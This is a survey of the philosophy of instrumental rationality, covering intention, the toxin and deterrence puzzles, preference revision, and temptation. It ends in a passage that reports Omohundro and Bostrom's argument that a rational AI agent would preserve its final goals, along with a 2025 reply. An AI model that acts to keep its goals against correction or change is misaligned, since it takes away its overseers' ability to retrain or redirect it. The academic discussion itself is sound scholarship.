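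Suppose a man baking a cake turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips the eggs and measures the flour. Checking on the cat does nothing for the cake, but he is still baking during this pause, and his end limits what else he may do. If a friend calls to ask for help moving house, he has to say no. Tenenbaum treats an intention to bake tomorrow as the same kind of action, except that the pause comes at the beginning. On this view, the man should keep his plans consistent and find means to carry them out because he is already pursuing the end.

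Tenenbaum's theory differs most from expected-utility theory when an end is indeterminate. Suppose a baker has not settled exactly how good his cake must be or when it must be ready. At any moment he would rather listen to the radio for another second than bake, and one second makes no difference to the cake, but if he always acts on that preference there will be no cake. Tenenbaum concludes that the baker may go back to baking even when he prefers the radio, and that he must do so often enough to get the cake made. If he doesn't, he may be irrational over the whole afternoon even though he was rational at each moment.

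The pain device puzzle that Andreou used to argue for restraint has the same structure. Warren Quinn devised it and called the wearer the self-torturer. In Tenenbaum's version, she receives $100,000 each time she raises the setting by a barely noticeable step, and she can never lower it. At the highest settings, she would gladly return all the money to be free of the pain.

According to Tenenbaum, decision theory implies that there is a last setting at which she may rationally stop. He finds this very implausible. Suppose back pain has already put her at the pain level of that setting, and a company offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that would make the pain worse by the same barely noticeable amount. It seems reasonable to accept this single offer. In the full series, however, her end of living a relatively pain-free life is at stake, so she may refuse a step she would prefer to take.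 She acts rationally if she stops at any setting where both the money and the pain are acceptable. Because no setting is best, settling for an acceptable one is then rational even for an agent with unlimited powers of calculation.

A planning agent could solve the puzzle by deciding in advance to stop at, say, the twentieth setting. Tenenbaum agrees that people often need such policies. A novelist who can take any single day off without endangering the book may never write it, and a rule of 2,000 words a week would help. But he regards the policy as an aid for people who lack practical judgement, which is the ability to do enough for a long-term end when nothing requires action on any particular day. A procrastinator has too little of this ability, and so does a writer who needs a schedule so strict that he can't go out on a beautiful day in March.

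### Objections and replies

Sarah Paul, Andreou and John Brunero criticised the theory in a symposium in Philosophical Inquiries (2023), to which Tenenbaum replied. Brunero imagines someone who has decided to swim in a race tomorrow and believes that he must register, but does not intend to register. The swimmer is incoherent even if he has done nothing about the race yet, and if he never does anything, his inactivity is not a pause in any action. Tenenbaum answers that turning down a party because of the race would already count as pursuing the end. If the swimmer has not done even that, the incoherence may lie in his beliefs, much as Harman suggested. This reply is awkward because the swimmer's failure to register looks like a practical fault from the start. Brunero suggests counting intentions about the future as basic attitudes alongside intentional actions, and Tenenbaum would lose little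 by accepting this.

Uncertainty raises another problem. Brunero describes Patty, a philosophy department head who wants permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses to do it and relies on lobbying, which may fail. She seems perfectly rational, yet she is not taking means that she knows to be sufficient. Tenenbaum answers that she is pursuing a different end, trying to get the post, and that lobbying is sufficient for this end. Paul objects that people who try to do something judge themselves by whether they succeed. A runner who is unsure of finishing tomorrow's marathon could stay at a party all night and still try to finish, but a rational runner goes home because the party would keep her from finishing.

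Tenenbaum replies that agents need different principles when they cannot be sure of success. Requiring them only to take some means that might work would be too weak, since someone who wanted a house could comply by chatting to a rich stranger who might buy him one. But if they always had to take the means most likely to work, they would have to ignore their other ends, so that principle would be too strong. He thinks trying has its own standards, which favour the means more likely to work when other things are equal. This accounts for Paul's runner, but he acknowledges that his treatment of risk needs more work. Expected-utility theory has a clear advantage here, since it lets us weigh a better chance of success against the cost to other ends.

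Andreou questions the idea of an acceptable stopping point. If the self-torturer would call the lowest setting satisfactory and the twentieth great, it seems irrational for her to stop at the lowest, even though no setting is best. Andreou proposes that an agent should choose from the highest such category available. Tenenbaum accepts such categories within a single end, such as a superb meal or an excellent car, but doubts that there could be a basis for one that covers money and pain together. However, the self-torturer's own judgement that a setting is great seems to be a sufficient basis. Without that judgement, Tenenbaum can criticise her for stopping at the lowest setting only if it does not give her enough money.

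The disagreement with planning theory is clearest in the case of Larry, who cannot rank being a professional footballer above or below being a stay-at-home father. He decides on football and buys $200 worth of equipment. Ten minutes later he decides to be a stay-at-home father instead, even though he now needs a $200 course for that. Tenenbaum does not consider him irrational unless he does this so often that he runs short of money. Andreou thinks he has made a mistake, because he could have had the same life without wasting $200. Her verdict is more convincing, and a presumption against reconsidering would have prevented the waste.

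Tenenbaum can criticise some changes of mind without such a presumption. He imagines a coward who sets out to find the Holy Grail, hears of a deadly rabbit on the road, and immediately gives up. She never fails to take the means to an end she still has, so she breaks no principle. Her fault is a limitation of her will, which prevents her from pursuing dangerous ends however good she thinks they are. Paul replies that words like "cowardice" name patterns of behaviour without explaining how to avoid them. A strict rule against reconsidering may be the best way to produce a good pattern, even if it demands more than rationality does on any single occasion. Tenenbaum could accept such a rule as another of his policies, but someone who follows it would still have to decide whether to break it when she can see that doing so once would do no harm.

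## The agent that changes its preferences to influence others

A readiness to act can also benefit an agent through its effect on other people. Suppose a lender can tell whether a borrower would repay her. Repaying will cost the borrower money, but he gets the loan only if he would repay it. Philosophers have studied extreme versions of this case, in which an agent benefits from intending an act that it would lose by performing. An agent cannot get this benefit if it intends only what will serve its preferences when the time comes to act. Some philosophers have responded by proposing new rules for choosing, while Duncan MacIntosh keeps the usual rule and argues that the agent should change its preferences.

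### Threats and toxins

Gregory Kavka described the deterrence paradox in 1978. In it, the leader of a nuclear power wants as little harm as possible to come to anyone. An enemy can read her character and will probably attack unless she would retaliate, so she can't deter it by bluffing. If the enemy does attack, retaliating will only add to the harm, because everyone will be dead afterwards and there will be no later attack to deter.

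Suppose that an attack costs 10 and retaliating costs a further 2.

| | She visibly would not retaliate | She visibly would retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of attack | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Loss if attacked | 10 | 12 |
| Expected loss | 8 | 0.6 |

Being ready to retaliate reduces her expected loss by 7.4. The lower chance of attack reduces it by 7.5, and the small chance of having to retaliate adds 0.1. But once the enemy has attacked, she loses 12 if she retaliates and only 10 if she holds back.

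Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle removes the enemy and the uncertainty. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention, and if she has it, the money will be in her account before she is due to drink. She doesn't have to drink to keep the money, but she may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for not drinking. By tomorrow afternoon, drinking would only make her ill. If she knows that tonight, it is hard to see how she could intend to do it.

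The leader will probably never have to carry out her threat, whereas the person who wins the million will certainly have to drink the toxin, though she will have the money as compensation.

### Changing the rule or changing the preferences

An agent that maximises act by act does badly in both cases. It would not retaliate, so the enemy is likely to attack, and it would not drink, so it cannot form the intention that earns the money.

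In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier proposed that an intention is rational if forming it maximises expected utility, and that an act is rational if it carries out a rational intention. On this view, if a leader maximises expected utility by intending to retaliate against an attack, the leader should form that intention and act on it if the enemy attacks anyway. In this approach, called constrained maximisation, the agent chooses its dispositions for their expected utility and then lets them limit its acts. Gauthier wanted to show that moral restraint can be rational. His main case was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two agents does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with those it expects to do the same, and so gains the trust of agents who can recognise its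 disposition.

Gauthier later found the result about retaliation unacceptable. In 1994 he counted an intention as rational only if the agent expects to be better off forming it and carrying it out than never having formed it. The intention to drink the toxin meets this condition, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. The intention to retaliate does not, because the leader would lose 12 by carrying it out and could have lost at most 10 without it.

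In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh objects that neither theory achieves its aim. Under both, the agent keeps its original desires, and those desires still determine which intentions are worth having. Before the enemy decides, the leader benefits from being disposed to retaliate. After an attack, she is better off by 2 if she drops the disposition. If acts are rational only when they express rational dispositions, retaliating is then irrational. The enemy can predict this, so the disposition never deters it. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem.

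His own proposal is that the leader should come to prefer retaliation. The table shows what each theory recommends when it works as intended.

| Theory | Leader's expected loss | If attacked | Toxin offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising act by act | 8 | Holds back | No money, no drink |
| Gauthier, 1984 | 0.6 | Retaliates | Wins the money and drinks |
| Gauthier, 1994 | 8 | Holds back | Wins the money and drinks |
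| Preference revision | 0.6 | Retaliates | Wins the money and drinks |

Preference revision has the same results as Gauthier's first theory, but its agent never acts against the preferences it has at the time.

### The argument for revising preferences

The argument that MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, gives for this can be set out in eight steps.

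1. A choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected utility by the preferences the agent has when choosing.
2. By her present preferences, the leader does better if the enemy expects her to retaliate.
3. The enemy can read her character, so it will expect this only if she really would retaliate.
4. If she is rational after an attack, she will retaliate only if that maximises expected utility by the preferences she then has.
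5. By her present preferences, it does not, since losing 12 is worse than losing 10.
6. So, if she is to stay rational, she can deter the enemy only by coming to prefer retaliation.
7. No other standard of rationality forbids this change.
8. So rationality requires her to change her preferences and, if the enemy attacks anyway, to retaliate.

The new preference should differ from the old one as little as possible. The leader still prefers to minimise harm, except after an attack by an enemy whom her readiness to retaliate had made less likely to attack. If she discovers that the enemy had been certain to attack regardless of her preferences, she has no preference for retaliating. The attack alone does not prove this, since an enemy whom her readiness made less likely to attack still does so with probability 0.05.

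Suppose her new preferences count letting such an enemy off as a further loss of 5. Holding back after an attack now means a loss of 15 for her, while retaliating still means a loss of 12. She therefore has no reason to revert to her old preferences, because reverting would lead her to hold back. This is an advantage over Gauthier's theories, in which the agent keeps her old desires and they undermine the disposition.

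Step 4 assumes that a rational agent's acts must follow its preferences. Some philosophers have reached a similar view from a theory of what intentions are. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff, 2002) describes Robert Audi's account, on which someone who adopts an intention to mow a lawn comes to want to mow it more than anything else. Mintoff doubts that intentions reduce to desires, preferences and beliefs in this way. If they do not, an agent might be able to intend to retaliate while still preferring not to, but it would then need a reason to act on the intention. Gauthier tried to supply one, but the reversion problem makes that difficult.

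The size of the numbers also matters less than one might expect. With the same probabilities, the argument supports adopting the new preference as long as the loss from retaliating is less than 150, fifteen times the loss from the attack. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has to reject one of the steps, and most objections target step 7.

### Stoicism and incoherence

Kavka, who refereed the 1992 paper, asked whether its proposal was a kind of Stoicism. MacIntosh takes a Stoic to be someone who stops caring about what she cannot affect, or learns to want whatever is going to happen. The leader instead changes what she cares about in order to change what the enemy does, and this makes her original aim, that there be less harm, more likely to succeed. This answers Kavka well, because it distinguishes the leader from an agent that drops a desire it cannot fulfil and feels better for having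 done so.

The charge of incoherence is that the leader both hates harm and prefers to inflict it. MacIntosh replies that she replaces one complete preference ranking with another, rather than adding a preference for retaliation to an unchanged aversion to harm. Her ranking is consistent at any one time. Rational choice requires a definite ranking whenever the agent chooses, but that ranking can change between choices.

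The toxin puzzle makes the objection harder to answer, because nausea feels the same whether or not somebody has paid for it, and it is hard to see how anyone could coherently dislike all nausea except this. MacIntosh says that the two preferences have different objects. The agent prefers a package that includes last night's intention and a million dollars, and she dislikes nausea without them. Distinctions this fine can make almost any set of choices look consistent, which was the difficulty with the tenant who disliked an apartment only when she had paid for it. Here the distinction has some content, since it implies that the agent would drink again if the billionaire repeated the offer. The preference is therefore coherent but odd, because she already has the attractive parts of the package by the time she drinks.

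### Can reasons produce a preference directly?

In MacIntosh's view, the leader's preferences change involuntarily, so the leader does not have to decide to have different values, which people usually cannot do. When someone sees good evidence that it is raining, she believes it without choosing to. When she learns that good grades are necessary for getting into graduate school, she comes to want good grades. He thinks a fully rational agent that saw the advantage of having a preference would acquire it just as automatically.

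MacIntosh recognises a weakness in the comparison. Evidence of rain supports the belief that it is raining, but the benefit of preferring retaliation does not seem to show anything good about retaliation. An agent might rationally respond to that benefit by wanting to prefer retaliation, and people often want desires they do not have. MacIntosh answers that in these special situations an argument that it is good to prefer something is also an argument for preferring it. But that is close to the conclusion he needs to establish, so someone who does not already accept it has little reason to agree.

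If an agent's preferences do not respond directly, MacIntosh suggests that she could use conditioning, a pill or suitable company. The leader should then include the cost of the treatment in her calculation, and the change is still worthwhile if that cost is less than 7.4. This makes the proposal more plausible for human beings, but it does not help with Kavka's toxin puzzle, whose rules exclude hypnosis and similar devices. MacIntosh accepts that some people may be unable to make the change. He says that they have an excuse but fall short of ideal rationality, and that it would be irrational for them to sign a contract for a house relying on money they cannot win.

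Kavka agreed that arranging such a change could be rational, but he regarded the result as corruption. He thought the leader might sensibly have a surgeon alter her or leave the decision to a machine, but that her existing preferences would prevent her from changing them directly. MacIntosh asks by what standard she is corrupt afterwards, since retaliating accords with her new preferences and acquiring them accorded with her old ones. Both philosophers would let her take the pill, so their disagreement about corruption matters in practice mainly when she has no pill or machine.

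Children may be a real example of the direct change. MacIntosh suggests that adults can tell what motivates young children and will trust them with treats only once they want to share for its own sake. A child's selfish desires therefore give it a reason to acquire unselfish ones. Children do come to care about fairness, but this could be because of habit and imitation rather than because caring is to their advantage.

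### Means, ends and bad faith

The leader adopts her preference for retaliation as a means of preventing harm. After an attack, that means has failed. Why doesn't she discard it, as someone would discard a ladder once the grapes they wanted to reach had fallen?

According to MacIntosh, the objection confuses an instrumental preference with an intrinsic preference acquired for instrumental reasons. An instrumental preference is for something because of what it will cause, and it lapses when the agent stops expecting that effect. An intrinsic preference is for something as an end. For instance, someone might take up music to make friends and come to love it for itself. If all her friends moved away, she would still want to play. The leader likewise comes to want retaliation as an end, and still wants it after deterrence fails.

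This distinction is sound, and it also answers another of Kavka's worries. He argued that if only earlier preferences can justify a preference, and only still earlier ones can justify those, nothing ultimately justifies caring whether any of them is fulfilled. MacIntosh replies that to have a basic preference for something is already to care about it. People may be born with their first preferences, which need no justification. They can still criticise a preference if replacing it would better achieve the thing preferred.

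The charge of bad faith is the most serious. The leader knows how terrible retaliation would be, and she makes herself want it because wanting it is useful. Making herself believe something because the belief was useful would be irrational. MacIntosh says that the two cases differ because beliefs should fit the evidence, while under an instrumental theory there is no such standard for basic preferences. The leader also does not deceive herself, since she believes throughout that retaliation causes harm and changes only her attitude to that harm.

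This reply succeeds against anyone who shares Hume's view that no end is irrational in itself, but not against someone who thinks preferences should track what is really good. MacIntosh therefore offers a more ambitious argument against every theory with a fixed aim, such as promoting the objective good. For any such aim, one can imagine a case in which the agent will achieve it only by forming an intention to act against it. Suppose that visiting a hypnotist would produce that intention. The theory requires the visit because it serves the aim, but it also forbids the intention and therefore, he argues, the visit. No true theory can require and forbid the same act, so he concludes that the rational aim must change with the situation.

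The weak point is the inference from forbidding the intention to forbidding the visit, since a theory can hold that the visit is rational and the intention it produces is irrational. Similarly, a sensible person might take a drug that will make her confused for an hour if a thief would otherwise torture her for the combination of a safe, but her good reason for taking it would not make her any less confused. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, considers this kind of reply and answers that a ban on desires for bad states is in effect also a ban on forming them. That follows only if the theory's verdict on a desire also applies to everything that causes it, and a believer in objective value can deny that it does. The charge of bad faith then remains open for those who reject Hume's view of ends.

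### When an agent may, must or must not change

The 2001 paper turns the argument into general rules for an agent whose present preferences are complete and consistent enough to guide its choices. Under these rules, whether the agent should change its preferences depends on how the change would affect its chances of getting what it now wants.

| Effect of the change on what it now wants | Verdict | Example |
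|---|---|---|
| More likely | It must change | A prisoner will get a shorter sentence only if he comes to care more about keeping agreements |
| Less likely | It must not change | A peach collector would stop looking for peaches |
| No difference | It may change | Peaches have become extinct, and the collector takes up philosophy |

Most preferences fall under the second verdict, because wanting something usually leads an agent to pursue it. An agent with no preferences may acquire any preference, but once it has some, they restrict which ones it may acquire next.

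Agents cannot choose all the changes in their preferences. MacIntosh discusses a person who most wants a demanding career and foresees that she will later be gripped by a desire for children. The future desire gives her no reason to act now unless she already wants to satisfy it, but, like bad weather, it affects what her present choices can achieve. If it would probably ruin the demanding career and leave her with temporary jobs, she should train for her second-choice career. Once the desire arrives, she acts on it, or perhaps on the last preferences she rationally held. MacIntosh does not settle which, though the answer would matter for someone who has been brainwashed.

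These rules judge every change by the preferences the agent has when making it. *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (MacIntosh 1993) describes a case where this matters. You want as many marbles as possible, and their owner will give you five if you come to hate marbles, and none otherwise. By your present preferences you should accept, even though you will then have five marbles and wish you had none.

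The paper's defence is that rational agents aim to fulfil their preferences, whether or not they will still want the result when it comes. People buy life insurance, for example, so that their families will be secure after they die, when they themselves will want and feel nothing. This is a strong argument against requiring an agent to enjoy what it achieves. But the insurance case differs from the marble case, where the agent survives to dislike the result. MacIntosh replies that an agent need not care now about satisfying a preference it does not yet have, and that an agent who does care has a further present preference to weigh. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that choices should be judged by the agent's present preferences, which a defender of prudence would dispute.

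Another objection is that a leader with such different values would be someone else, so she could not achieve her own ends by changing. MacIntosh imagines Christ acquiring the values of Dr. Strangelove, the scientist in Stanley Kubrick's film about nuclear war. He argues that Christ would remain the same person if he made the change for reasons, just as people remain the same when their beliefs change, though he might not if he were brainwashed. The leader's case does not depend on this answer, because she wants less harm, and that can come about whoever she becomes.

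### The charge that rational choice is self-defeating

Gauthier and the philosopher Edward McClennen used cases like these to argue that standard rational choice theory is self-defeating, because agents who follow it satisfy their preferences less well than agents who follow some other theory. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek traces their argument to a view about justification, on which a choice procedure is correct if and only if it succeeds by the agent's own standards.

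Preference revision is one defence, because an agent that revises its preferences maximises at every step and still gets the benefits. Another defence denies that a procedure should be judged by its success. Verbeek draws on David Velleman's argument that we should discover the correct procedure by theoretical reasoning. If people chose a procedure for its results, they would already be using some procedure to choose, and its correctness would also be in question.

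No procedure does best with every billionaire. One could pay a million dollars only to people who have always maximised act by act, which would leave constrained maximisers poorer. Another could reward only people whose basic preferences had never been open to revision for gain, and MacIntosh's agent would get nothing. His claim that no style of deliberation can be expected to do better therefore needs a restriction on what other agents may reward. Missing out on money because someone rewards a different way of thinking is weak evidence that one's own is mistaken.

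One can also accept the test of success and argue that an ordinary maximiser can pass it without changing her preferences. When the time comes to drink, drinking lowers her payoff from that moment on. But forming the intention and drinking is the best complete course she can plan, because she cannot intend to drink while expecting to pour the toxin away. On this defence, rationality can concern the complete course. Suppose the billionaire required only an intention to give back one dollar of the million. If only later payoffs counted, a rational person could not form even that intention and would miss out on $999,999 to avoid giving back a dollar, which seems absurd.

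Critics can object, as Bratman did in his point about bootstrapping, that intending to do something does not create a reason to do it. Defenders answer that the reason for drinking is the same as the reason for forming the intention, which is that the whole course of action was worth taking. This answer is more persuasive for the toxin than for deterrence, because the person who drinks is still far better off than if she had refused the offer, whereas the leader who retaliates is worse off than if she had never made the threat, and only its prospects before the attack could justify it. The one-dollar case may also seem easy because most people would return a dollar out of gratitude, which is an ordinary reason to do it.

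Even if the defence is right, some people may be unable to form these intentions. How much control people have over their intentions is an empirical question, and more people could presumably intend to return one dollar than to return most of the million. A person with a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding could still rationally try, since the attempt would be worth about $1,000 before accounting for the illness. But if she knows for certain that she would pour the toxin away, she cannot win the money by trying.

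## The agent that can choose what to want

MacIntosh's leader comes to prefer retaliation in order to change what an enemy does. If the fox under the vine stops wanting grapes, it changes only itself, because it has nobody to influence.

### The fox's fourth option

Suppose the fox can stop wanting grapes, perhaps through some effort of attention, and that doing so reduces its utility by 1. This act is worth −1 by the fox's present desire, because the fox ends up without grapes, which is worth 0, and the effort subtracts 1. Walking away is worth 0. By this standard, the fox should never make the effort to stop wanting grapes, however poor its chances of getting them.

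Now suppose that the fox's feelings count as well, and that an unmet want feels like −6. If the ladder works with probability p, fetching it yields 10 − 3 = 7 when it works and −6 − 3 = −9 when it fails. The expected value is

7p − 9(1 − p) = 16p − 9

Removing the want is still worth −1, because the fox loses 1 by removing it and then has no unmet want. The fox should therefore fetch the ladder only if 16p − 9 is greater than −1, so p must exceed 0.5.

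| Act | Judged by present desire | With feelings included |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ladder | 10p − 3 | 16p − 9 |
| Walk away, still wanting grapes | 0 | −6 |
| Remove the want | −1 | −1 |

With the original probability of 0.7, the ladder is best in both columns. With a probability of 0.4, it is worth 1 in the first column and −2.6 in the second, so the fox should fetch the ladder by the first standard and stop wanting grapes by the second. The verdicts differ because the standard of evaluation differs between the columns, while the fox's beliefs, costs and rule for choosing stay the same.

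The threshold of 0.5 also depends on the fox having to choose between the two acts. If it can try the ladder first and remove the want only after a failure, the plan is worth 7p + (1 − p)(−3 − 1) = 11p − 4, ignoring any discomfort in between. This is better than removing the want at once whenever p is above 3/11, or about 0.27, so the option to remove the want later makes the ladder worth trying at a lower chance of success.

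The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after Aesop's fable, in which a fox fails to reach some grapes and then declares them sour. In it, he wrote about adaptive preferences, which adjust to what a person can get. He meant a process that people do not choose or notice, and he distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want what is available, which is what the fox that pays 1 does. Elster worried that if we judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, those who have given up wanting what they cannot have will seem well off. The second column of the table has the same defect, because someone could raise the fox's score by making it want the grapes less, without giving it any.

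In 2021 the economist Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors published a theory of chosen preferences. Its central assumption is that people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. People evaluate future outcomes partly by their current worldview and partly by the one they expect to have. The weight each worldview gets depends on a trait that Bernheim and his co-authors call mindset flexibility.

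The fox can illustrate what the weights do. Let λ be the weight on its future outlook. By its current outlook, being without grapes is worth −6, and by the outlook it would have after losing the want, it is worth 0. Removing the want is then worth

(1 − λ)(−6) + λ · 0 − 1 = 6λ − 7

A fox with λ = 0 values removing the want at −7, so it would rather walk away, which it values at −6. A fox with λ = 1 values removing the want at −1, as in the table. The fox prefers removing the want to walking away when λ is above one sixth. Bernheim and his co-authors find that their model can produce many patterns of behaviour over time, and they use it to explain various observed phenomena. In such a model, the standard of evaluation is a fact about the agent's psychology, which leaves open which weight the agent ought to use.

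### What makes a preference change

In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if no other preference or belief grounds it. Someone who stops wanting a ladder after learning it is too short has lost only a derived preference. Changes in fundamental preferences are harder to model because new information does not explain them.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List trace preferences to the properties of the options. Only some properties motivate the agent at any time, and a fixed weighing relation ranks the possible combinations of properties. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, a student called Paris is choosing between medicine, which has a great professor; physics, which involves a lot of mathematics; and biology, which has neither. Her weighing relation ranks the professor above the mathematics, and either one above having neither.

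| What motivates Paris | Her preferences |
|---|---|
| Professor and mathematics | Medicine, then physics, then biology |
| Professor only | Medicine, then physics and biology equally |
| Mathematics only | Physics, then medicine and biology equally |
| Neither | All three equally |

If Paris stops caring who teaches her, she comes to prefer physics to medicine, although she has learned nothing new about either. Similarly, the fox would lose interest in grapes if their sweetness no longer motivated it.

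Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that this model explains every change in preference. If Paris's weighing relation ranked every combination that includes mathematics below having neither property, no shift in motivation could make her prefer physics to medicine. But people sometimes become enthusiastic about what they used to dislike. The weighing relation is also much like a preference itself, so the model explains how derived preferences change while something more fundamental stays fixed.

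Their own theory adds a measure of how committed an agent is to each preference, which differs from how strong the preference is. Most people would do very little to have $1,010 in the bank instead of $1,000, but it might take a conversion to a religion of poverty to reverse that preference. A fickle lover has a strong preference that may last only a day or two. In the model, an experience pushes the agent towards a new preference with some intensity. The agent changes only if the intensity exceeds its total commitment to the preferences it would have to give up, and it then adopts the ranking that gives up the least. Suppose Paris and another medical student, Doyle, both see a patient die, and the experience pushes each of them towards physics with an intensity of 7. Doyle switches because his commitment to preferring medicine is 6, while Paris stays because hers is 8.

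The theory explains why a paper cut should not make a student change her degree. Testing it would require measuring the intensity of an experience without looking at whether the person changed, which Strohmaier and Messerli admit would be difficult. Without such a measure, one could always explain Doyle's switch afterwards by saying that his commitment was low.

### Choosing for a later self

An agent that can predict how its preferences will change must still decide which preferences should guide its choice. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss Anne, who would rather travel than have a child and settle down, but thinks she would prefer being settled if she had a child.

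The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs defends the simplest rule, which is to maximise expected utility by one's present preferences. Under this rule, Anne should keep travelling. If she cares about what her later self will want, her present preferences already reflect this. But the rule can be harsh, since it supports a man who hates the idea of retiring to go fishing and saves less now so that his older self can't afford to.

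Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed that Anne should ask which preferences she would prefer to have. A drug addict, for example, may want the drug but also want to stop wanting it. The question helps when someone's preferences about preferences are stable, but becoming a mother could change Anne's too.

Richard Pettigrew treats Anne's past, present and future selves as a group and averages their utilities. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with the following numbers.

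| Self | Weight | Settling down | Travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Future | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Anne should therefore travel. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so utilities of 4 and 2 would represent her future self's preferences just as well as 2 and 1. With 4 and 2, settling down scores 2.0 and travelling 1.9. Isaacs objects to Pettigrew's approach because averaging requires a common scale for the different selves, and a person's choices between gambles at one time do not provide one.

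The weights are also controversial. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves that are closely connected with the present one, for instance through shared memories and values, and thinks Anne owes her past self something for its sacrifices. Strohmaier and Messerli hesitate to include such moral considerations in a theory of instrumental rationality.

Anne may not even know what her future utilities will be. L. A. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child cannot know what having one would be like for her, and so cannot assign it a value. In response, Pettigrew treats the unknown utility as one more uncertainty. If 40 per cent of similar parents value having children at 2 and the other 60 per cent at 4, the expected value is 0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 4 = 3.2. This is a sensible way to use other people's experience, but it again requires a common scale, this time to compare the utilities of different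 people.

### What the models leave out

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009), Spohn argues that the usual models lack information that any good rule would need. They represent a person's future as a branching tree, with a stage of the person at each point of choice who has their own options, probabilities and utilities. The person can work backwards from what later stages will do, as the tenant with foresight did, or keep resolutely to an initial plan. Spohn thinks that either can be reasonable, but that nothing in the tree determines which one is.

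He supports this with pairs of cases. In one, a man reads a beautiful travel brochure late in the evening and wants to book a holiday for €3,000. He can resolve to book it in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether he is still excited. In the other, he is about to walk down a street where hawkers sell trinkets. He does not want one for €20 or even for €5, but the hawkers may persuade him to buy one if he listens. He can close his mind to them or hear them out.

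The same decision tree represents both cases. The man values one option at 1 and the other at 0, and he can either protect this preference or accept an even chance that it will reverse. If he then acts on whatever he prefers, then by his present preferences, protection is worth 1 and openness 0.5. Yet many people would think it sensible to sleep on the holiday decision and to ignore the hawkers.

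According to Spohn, the tree omits whether the man regards the new point of view as better or worse than his present one. In *Strategic Rationality*, he proposes that agents classify their possible future selves as superior, inferior or incomparable. Education leads to a superior position and brainwashing to an inferior one, while a change of taste may lead to one that is merely different. Roughly, an agent should seek superior positions, guard against inferior ones and not care about incomparable ones.

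Spohn's other pair of examples concerns changes of belief and is less convincing. A patient should take a free test that might make him certain whether he has a disease. A forgetful traveller who knows his train leaves at either eight or eleven should write down both times, in case he wakes up certain of only one. Spohn gives both cases the same probabilities. But the patient expects to be right if the test makes him certain, whereas the traveller has no reason to expect this of his memory. An ordinary model can represent that difference in each man's current probabilities.

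The holiday and the trinkets are harder to distinguish in this way, because a new taste need not be right or wrong about anything. One could add the man's distrust of brochures to his present utilities, and Spohn accepts that a more detailed tree might separate the two cases, but he expects new pairs to raise the same problem. His own proposal lets the agent judge how to rank its future selves, so a fanatic could rank every self that has doubts as inferior and avoid anyone who might cause them. If the fox regards not wanting grapes as merely a different point of view, Spohn's rule gives it no reason to seek the change, and only relief from discomfort could justify a loss of 1.

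### Temptation

Anne's new preferences would probably last, but a tempted person's preferences soon change back. Thoma discusses such cases in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). For example, a woman plans to watch one episode of a show during her coffee break and then return to work. After the first episode she wants another, and after the second she wishes she had stopped at one.

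| Time | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode | None | Two |
| After the first episode | Two episodes | One | None |
| After the second episode | One episode | None | Two |

If she is sure she will give in, her choice at the start is between two episodes and none, so she watches none. But at all three times she prefers one episode to none. She would do better by her own preferences if she could watch one and stop, which makes resisting temptation seem instrumentally rational.

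Thoma argues that this conclusion does not follow if an agent's preferences over outcomes are the standard of instrumental rationality. When the woman is tempted, the standard changes with her preferences, and by the new standard watching a second episode is best.

Gauthier's theory of 1994 seems to solve the problem. It requires that carrying out a plan be better for the agent than never having made it. The woman's plan passes this test because, even when tempted, she prefers one episode to none. But Gauthier also has to show that this way of deliberating serves her preferences best, and while she is tempted, a way of deliberating that allows two episodes would serve them better. Gauthier also pointed out that a tempted person may still want to resist similar temptations in future. That gives her a reason to adopt a general rule, but she would prefer a rule with an exception for today.

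McClennen suggested that the stages of a person's life can cooperate, since each prefers one episode to none. Thoma replies that this depends on how closely the stages are related. If they are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the plan. The later stage is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of his field without asking. The farmer has no instrumental reason to return the favour. If the stages are one agent, that agent has changed her mind, and sticking to the plan is like insisting on helping a neighbour who no longer wants help.

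The alternative is to judge the woman by deeper desires that her preferences may misrepresent. If those desires consistently favour one episode, she should stop after one because that is what she really wants, and she does not need Gauthier's or McClennen's argument. If they shift along with her preferences, the original problem returns. Thoma finds that an argument like Gauthier's could help in one special case, where the woman's deeper desires fit either ranking equally well. She then has reason to stick to one ranking throughout, because switching may leave her with no television at all, which is worse than one episode on both rankings.

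Thoma favours the appeal to deeper desires, and Sinhababu's dispositional strengths are one candidate for what those desires are. This appeal accounts well for many cases of temptation, but it requires evidence about what the person really wants, and a preference's being brief is not enough. In Andreou's example, a woman makes a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her brief preference may express what she cares about better than her earlier resolution did.

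### Must an agent keep its ends?

In work on artificial intelligence, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that a rational agent with almost any final goal would have reason to preserve it, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps pursuing it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but deny that abandoning it is instrumentally irrational.

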